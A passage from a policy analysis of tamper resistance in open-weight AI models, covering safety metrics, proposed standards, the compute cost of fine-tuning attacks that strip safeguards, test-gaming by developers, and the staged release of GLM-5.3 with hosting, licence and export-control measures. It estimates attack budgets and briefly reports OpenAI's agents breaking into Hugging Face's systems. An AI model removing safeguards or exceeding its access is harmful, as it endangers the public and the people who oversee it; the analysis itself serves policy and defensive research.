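Suppose two models both start with a safety score *S* of 0.7 and end the attack at 0.3, while *C* stays at 0.6. Model A's safety score stays at 0.7 until step 400, whereas model B's has fallen to 0.3 by step 100. The product *S* · *C* is 0.42 before the fall, averages 0.30 over the 100 steps in which it falls, and is 0.18 afterwards.

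- Model A: (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.396
- Model B: (100 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.204

A test before and after the attack would score the two models equally, although an attacker needs at least four times as many steps to break model A.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini came first with 0.358 and the TAR model last with 0.145. A hardened version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. That difference of 0.005 means little, because changing one attack setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

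The integral would make a poor pass mark because the formula counts unusable answers as safety. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model must often have given no usable answer.

Multiplying the two scores also lets a high capability score offset a low safety score. A model with *S* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.9 gets the same 0.36 as one with *S* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.4, even though the first gets 60% of the hazardous questions right and would help an attacker far more. TamperBench avoids this problem by scoring harm separately and using general ability only to decide which attacks count.

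TamperTest covers only fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that some safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning fail under changes that take less compute and involve no training.

### Who proposes to judge models this way

The main proposals call for research, testing or standards, but none sets a minimum level of tamper resistance or includes draft legislation that would.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open research problems, several of them about measuring and improving tamper resistance. They note that there is no standard procedure for tampering tests. They also reviewed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of training for tamper resistance. They consider it unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to hinder misuse meaningfully, and that uncertainty would be a weak basis for demanding a legal minimum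 now.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as "not a policy document". Its priorities include methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from open models, and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train that knowledge back in. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. Casper was one of its lead writers, so its agreement with his agenda is not independent support for that agenda.

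Tse and colleagues come closer to a release criterion. They propose requiring worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before release and giving auditors full access to the weights. However, they don't say what result should stop a release, so in regulatory terms their proposal is a process duty. The framework is a recommendation to developers rather than a law.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of CFG, the think tank that favours stricter conditions for more capable models, propose a standard that would tie each release to "concrete, testable safety criteria". They ask government AI safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and documented test methods. They consider formal certification ideal but too slow for now. They mention TAR as a promising early technique but set no pass mark for it or any other defence. They also note that the AI Risk Management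 Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary.

The EU code of practice comes closest to a legal duty. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning, but sets no numerical threshold. If the AI Office accepted a common test as evidence of robustness, a tamper-resistance standard could take effect without new legislation.

Gomes also notes that removing safeguards takes too little computing to trigger duties for the people who do it. A tamper-resistance standard would avoid this problem because it would apply to the original developer before release.

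### What a rule would have to fix

In terms of R(M, A, B), a rule must define the attacks in A, set the budget B, and specify how testers will measure the result. It must also set a limit, name a tester and give a date. The following values are hypothetical.

| What the rule must fix | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Attack class | Any change to the weights or internal signals, with or without training |
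| Budget | $10,000 of computing, plus a dataset and a stated amount of expert time |
| Harm measure | Accuracy on unpublished questions about dangerous biology |
| Pass mark | At most 40% in the most successful attempt that keeps 90% of general ability |
| Tester | A government institute with full access to the weights |
| Date | Before publication, using the prices and attacks known at the time |

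A tamper-resistance standard has to cover a broad class of attacks, because testing against a narrow one can make a model look much more resistant than it is. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define a guarantee as a minimum number of training updates that holds for every attack in a stated family. They attacked the filtered and unfiltered models from Deep Ignorance for 293 updates. The filtered model reached 58.5% on the biology questions used in the attack, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. But the filtered model reached 69.3% after a change to its weights that took little compute and left its answers the same. A rule that counted only training updates would have missed this preparation and overstated the filter's protection.

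The experiment doesn't show that filtering is useless. The attacks were short, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion about the Deep Ignorance models to these runs. On questions outside the training set, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, but three runs of each are too few to tell whether the gap is real.

Rosati and colleagues' theoretical result applies more widely. They prove that an information-theoretic measure of how much a model's weights reveal about a set of harmful data cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. They construct a simple model that contains none of this information and still recovers in one update. Even if a developer showed that it had removed the data, a regulator would therefore still need the model to be tested with an actual attack.

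The choice of harm measure can also change the result. After hostile attacks, the undefended Llama 3 8B assistant received an average harm score of 0.85 from TamperBench's main judge and 0.76 from a second automatic judge. Under a limit of 0.8, the model would fail with the main judge but pass with the second. Both judges give higher scores to convincing answers, so a convincing but incorrect recipe for a weapon could score as harmful.

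The Singapore Consensus recommends studies of how much a model increases an attacker's abilities, along with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Such studies would be better evidence than automatic scores, but a tester could hardly repeat one for 40 variations of each attack. A practical rule might have testers use automatic scores to find the worst version of the model, then study that version with human participants.

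Any strict limit on harmful answers after tampering would currently prevent the release of every model TamperBench tested. A limit on dangerous knowledge is more achievable, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 35% on biology questions before any attack.

### What the computing costs

The budget is easiest to understand by pricing one attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. With the usual formula, and a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the calculation is:

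- Computing: 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.
- Time: (1.2 × 10^19) / (4 × 10^14) ≈ 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours on one chip.
- Cost: about $17 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or $35 at $4.

O'Brien and colleagues' run took 17 hours on two chips, about four times the chip time in this estimate. The run would cost only $68 at the lower price.

An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. Trying 40 variations, as TamperBench did, would cost about $700 by the formula and $2,700 at the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved. Data could cost far more, since the research datasets and tests behind Deep Ignorance cost over $200,000 to create. The attacker must also know how to choose the data, run the training and recognise whether the answers are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users will probably lack the skill or incentive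 to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern.

Computing may therefore be the least demanding part of the attack, in which case a budget that counts only compute would leave out the larger obstacles. A model may pass because the tester ran out of time while assembling the dataset. If the rule supplies a good dataset, the test shows what happens once someone has done that work, which is more useful for a model that will stay in circulation for years.

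A fixed sum also buys less fine-tuning for larger models. At $2 an hour, $10,000 would pay for fine-tuning the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 174 billion tokens, nearly a third as many as it was originally trained on. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, it would pay for only 12 billion tokens.

A sensible test budget would not exceed the cost of training a replacement model. At the same rates, the computing needed to train the smaller model from scratch would cost about $32,000, so requiring it to withstand a $1 million attack would be pointless. For the larger model, trained on 50 trillion tokens, the computing would cost about $42 million, so a $1 million test would make sense. A regulator could set the budget as a percentage of the original training cost, but a model trained more efficiently would then face a weaker test than an equally capable one.

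### Objections to a cost-based pass mark

A model that passes the test in 2027 may be vulnerable to an attack invented in 2029, when nobody can patch it. Supporters of a standard can reply that the test could include a safety margin. The margin needed to cover falling computing prices is easy to calculate. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, an attack that costs $10,000 at release will cost about $1,700 five years later. For the attack to still cost $10,000 then, a regulator would have to require that it cost about $60,000 at release.

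Nobody can calculate a margin for new methods in the same way. Within months, the re-test of TAR reduced its claimed resistance from thousands of steps to hundreds, and a later discovery could similarly undermine the result of a model that had passed an official test. A regulator could withdraw the model's certificate and ask hosting sites to stop distributing it, but existing copies would remain. The reply is stronger for models that lack dangerous knowledge, because an attacker with a better method must still supply that knowledge.

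Sharing an altered model also cuts the cost to each user. If an attack costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost works out to $10 per person. A pass mark based on what an ordinary user could afford would therefore be far too low.

But somebody has to pay to alter the model first, and most people who could pay a large sum have little reason to share the result. A hobbyist who spends $20 on removing refusals may post the model for fun, but a hobbyist is much less likely to spend $200,000, and a government that spends that much would probably keep the model secret. A high pass mark could therefore reduce the number of altered models in circulation, even though it wouldn't stop a rich attacker. The regulator would have to set it above the budget of the richest person or group likely to share, which might be a company that sells access to altered models.

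Developers may also train their models to pass the test without making them generally safer. Hossain and colleagues showed how this could happen when they tuned one defence against a deliberately weak attack on a Qwen model. The harm score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but under a full-strength attack it was still at least 0.82. A regulator who used only the weak attack would have certified a model that offered almost no protection.

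The usual remedy is to keep some of the attacks secret. If the attacks are varied enough, a developer's best way to prepare is to make the model resist tampering in general, which is the purpose of the rule. The regulator would also have to limit how often a developer can resubmit a failed model, since the developer learns something about the test from each failure.

A developer whose model fails against a secret attack will want to see the attack and check that the tester ran it properly. The regulator could disclose it after the decision, but other developers could then train against it. The tester would have to keep inventing new attacks, so passes from 2027 and 2028 would not be comparable.

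## GLM-5.3: staged release, and duties for those who distribute the weights

Even without an agreed standard for tamper resistance, a developer that doubts its safeguards can delay releasing the weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model whose hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

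### From security partners to public weights

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after testing and strengthening its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to admit more users gradually and to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. *GLM-5.3*, by the technology company noze, says the weights were published on 25 August, three days earlier than planned.

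Subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model from launch, without waiting for the partners to finish, as van Weelie (2026) reports in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*. The cheapest subscription cost $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This early access made the stages less distinct than the announcement suggests, but it was much less risky than publishing the weights because Z.AI could still filter subscribers' requests and close their accounts. The public had already been using the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it, and Z.AI published its weights while those of the larger model were still due.

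In Concordia AI and Z.AI's joint framework, Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They say Z.AI published the full weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. They cite Z.AI's post of 14 August, which could only describe the company's plans. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI and may know how the evaluations turned out. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluations.

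The time for outside testing was also short. Only six full working days fell between the launch and 25 August, while the EU code of practice treats 20 business days as long enough for most outside evaluations. Z.AI may have started testing earlier, but a developer that announces a publication date before its partners have finished testing makes the publication harder to cancel.

Z.AI said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The downloaded model retains the training but doesn't come with those systems. The model card for the published weights lists the same cybersecurity scores as the announcement, so the weights presumably include the skills that Z.AI meant to keep for verified users. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the public model.

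The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. How much the head start helped depends on how many flaws software maintainers had fixed by 25 August, which the number of discoveries doesn't show.

### Z.AI's scores and the outside evidence

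Z.AI's model card gives these results on three cybersecurity tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

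Baptista and Chen attribute the Anthropic figures to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and say nobody had independently verified Z.AI's results. noze adds that Z.AI's ExploitGym notes don't list the two US models among those Z.AI tested, so their scores come from elsewhere.

An earlier claim by Z.AI gives some reason for caution. The company placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test CAISI had built itself. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 about equal on cybersecurity. The independent evidence on GLM-5.3 in the DeepLearning.AI article concerns general ability, where the model tied with Kimi K3.

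If the ExploitBench scores are roughly right, Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's score of 24% through further training alone, since GLM-5.3 has the same base model. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June, and an outsider with Z.AI's training tasks, computing and staff could presumably have made a similar improvement. In terms of R(M, A, B), the worst case for GLM-5.2 on this test was therefore at least about 54% for a budget B equal to whatever Z.AI spent.

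OpenAI achieved very little when it tried to train gpt-oss in cybersecurity, but Z.AI's result is a reason to doubt that the model was close to its limit. A developer with better training data may get much further. Few attackers could match Z.AI's resources, though a rival company or a government might.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cybersecurity tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Next Web. An attacker wouldn't have needed to alter the model to get this kind of help.

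A refusal test is more informative about an open-weight model when the model fails than when it passes, because a failure shows that even someone with no technical skill can get an answer. GLM-5.2 would have failed a refusal requirement, though Z.AI could have met it with ordinary refusal training. SaferAI's result doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which Z.AI says it trained to reject malicious tasks. The model card gives no refusal rate for GLM-5.3.

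### Lower thresholds for open release

Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier, and to misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of human control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They assess a release along four dimensions:

- deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and under what oversight;
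- threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, including careless users and faults in the model;
- enabling capability, which for an open-weight model means what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the environment, the threats and the model's capability exceeds what society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment and the threats worse at any level of capability, because anyone can run the model anywhere. To keep the total risk the same, the developer has to withhold the model at a lower level of capability than it would if it kept the weights private.

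An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the adjustment. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a hosted model for a serious cyberattack, and the host's filters and account checks stop 950 of them. If each of the other 50 has a 2% chance of success, one attack succeeds on average. Once the weights are published, all 1,000 can proceed, and the expected number rises to 20. The chance of success would have to fall to 0.1% to bring it back to one. Defenders would also have the published model, which would offset part of the increase. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and don't propose figures like these.

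The judgment places a release in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take measures to reduce it | Restricts or stages access, for example to vetted researchers or its own servers |
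| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

The framework lists full publication only under the green zone, so by the criteria it co-authored, Z.AI needed to show that a maliciously fine-tuned GLM-5.3 posed a broadly acceptable risk. The model card contains no such evidence. Z.AI's period of restricted access looks like the yellow zone, but restricting access stops reducing risk once the weights are public.

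A society's resilience is hard to factor into a decision to publish weights. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. A developer that hosts its model can restrict access to countries with good defences, but published weights reach every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to set the threshold for the least prepared country.

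They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted ones. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far behind needs only light checks. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws and well behind at exploiting them, so the developer's choice of test could determine how much scrutiny the model gets.

Z.AI has an interest in a framework that lets companies publish frontier models, and this one leaves developers to weigh the risks without fixed numbers. (Wagner, who praised the delay, also gave the authors feedback.) But the framework doesn't simply defend Z.AI's practice, since lower thresholds, tests under adversarial fine-tuning and full access for auditors would all make it harder for the company to publish its next model.

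### Duties for sites and companies that host the model

If a developer misjudges a release, other organisations may still be able to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues think the main remaining ways to do this are through the platforms that distribute the weights and the companies that deploy them.

| Measure | Copies it can affect | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for sites that store weights | Originals and altered versions on the site | Files people already have, and copies elsewhere |
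| Duties for companies that run the model for customers | Copies on those companies' servers | Copies on machines that users control |
| Licence terms | Copies held by people the developer can find and sue | Anonymous copies, and derivatives posted without the terms |
| Warnings and lists of prohibited uses | Copies whose users read and respect them | Copies held by people who intend harm |
| Export controls | Unpublished weights and hosted models within the government's jurisdiction | Weights already public, especially from foreign developers |

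Sites that host weights already have some of the tools needed to restrict access. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, uses the site's own access controls to reproduce Z.AI's partner application form. Visitors must log in, review the conditions and wait for manual approval. A law could require sites to apply such checks to dangerous models and their derivatives. Because a few accounts produce a large share of derivatives, this could noticeably reduce casual access.

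A site would have to act quickly. By 2 September, eight days after the publication date noze gives, people had downloaded one set of compressed GLM-5.3 files 74,544 times. The site would also have to recognise an altered copy under a new name. Researchers have developed ways to infer which model a derivative came from and to mark weights so that copies remain identifiable, but Tse and colleagues note that a determined person can defeat both.

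For a model as large as GLM-5.3, duties on companies that run it may achieve more. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 753 gigabytes and need at least ten 80-gigabyte chips to hold them, so many users will rely on a company that can filter their requests and close their accounts.

An outcome-based requirement makes sense again here, because the hosting company controls the version its customers use. A regulator can test that version, filters included, and require it to block a stated share of harmful requests. The rule wouldn't cover an attacker who rents bare chips and installs a private copy, or a host in a country that doesn't enforce it. noze also reports that laboratories can already run compressed versions of GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

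### Licence terms and notices

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The GLM-5.3 licence adds a condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. If a company runs or fine-tunes models for others, and it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over 12 months, it must pass Z.AI's security review before using GLM-5.3 or a derivative commercially.

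That condition applies only to the largest cloud companies, which are probably the most likely to run filters anyway. noze says it is the only condition added to a licence that otherwise follows the MIT text almost word for word. A small business could therefore sell access to a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals and break no safety term. GLM-5.3 Flash is under the plain MIT licence, so even the largest companies need no review for it. Kimi K3's licence covers more businesses, since it requires commercial agreements from companies that offer to run or fine-tune the model. Those agreements need not include any safety terms, however.

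Stricter terms can also disappear as people pass a model on. Someone can download a model whose licence prohibits cyberattacks, alter it, and post it under a new name without the prohibition. Tse and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), which found that derivatives on hosting sites don't reliably keep the original restrictions. The developer may still have a legal claim, but it has to find the copy and identify who posted it. A hosting site could help by attaching the original terms to every derivative it recognises.

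TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, also wants clearer terms. As Tse and colleagues describe its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a download. (They call the document version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026, in their bibliography.)

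These are recommendations, and much of what TC260 recommends is providing information. A notice could help a company that doesn't know its fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards, but it won't stop someone who removed them on purpose. Z.AI's licence came out about three weeks before version 3.0. According to noze, it has no list of prohibited uses, so Z.AI would have to add one to follow TC260's advice.

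### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Because Anthropic controlled the servers, the shutdown applied to every copy customers could use, including those used by Americans, whom the order didn't target.

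Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is an American developer's decision to publish, since the government can act while the weights are still private. Another is the supply of chips, because a large model is of little use to someone who can't run it.

GLM-5.3 shows the limits of both. A Chinese company developed it, and the weights are already public. According to noze, its model card explains how to run it on Ascend chips, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need hardware from the American company Nvidia. Chip controls could still make it more expensive to run many copies at once or to train the model further.

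### The dispute over restricting open weights

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with near state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models to exploit security flaws, a control that Z.AI gave up when it published the weights.

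Z.AI's own figures support part of Brockman's argument. GLM-5.3 scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss partly by showing that comparable open-weight models already existed, and Z.AI would find it hard to make the same case about GLM-5.3's exploitation abilities.

The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites July tests by the US and UK institutes in which Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. These results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was far behind those models, but weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests.

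Z.AI argues that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and that a few providers of hosted models shouldn't control access to them. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading US models blocked the work. A hosted service for vetted defenders could meet this need, but only if it admits small organisations before an emergency or very quickly during one.

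Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI sells access to hosted models, and Z.AI attracts users to its paid services by giving models away.

Users outside the United States and China have a different concern, which is that they could lose access to open models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a question of AI sovereignty. When Washington issued the June order, a foreign hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, but nobody could have switched off a model the hospital had downloaded. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release hard to correct but also protects users from being cut off by a supplier or a foreign government.

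That protection may become more valuable. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the United States and China on AI. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If the United States restricted only its own developers, Z.AI could keep releasing open models, and countries that wanted models they could run themselves would depend more on Chinese ones.
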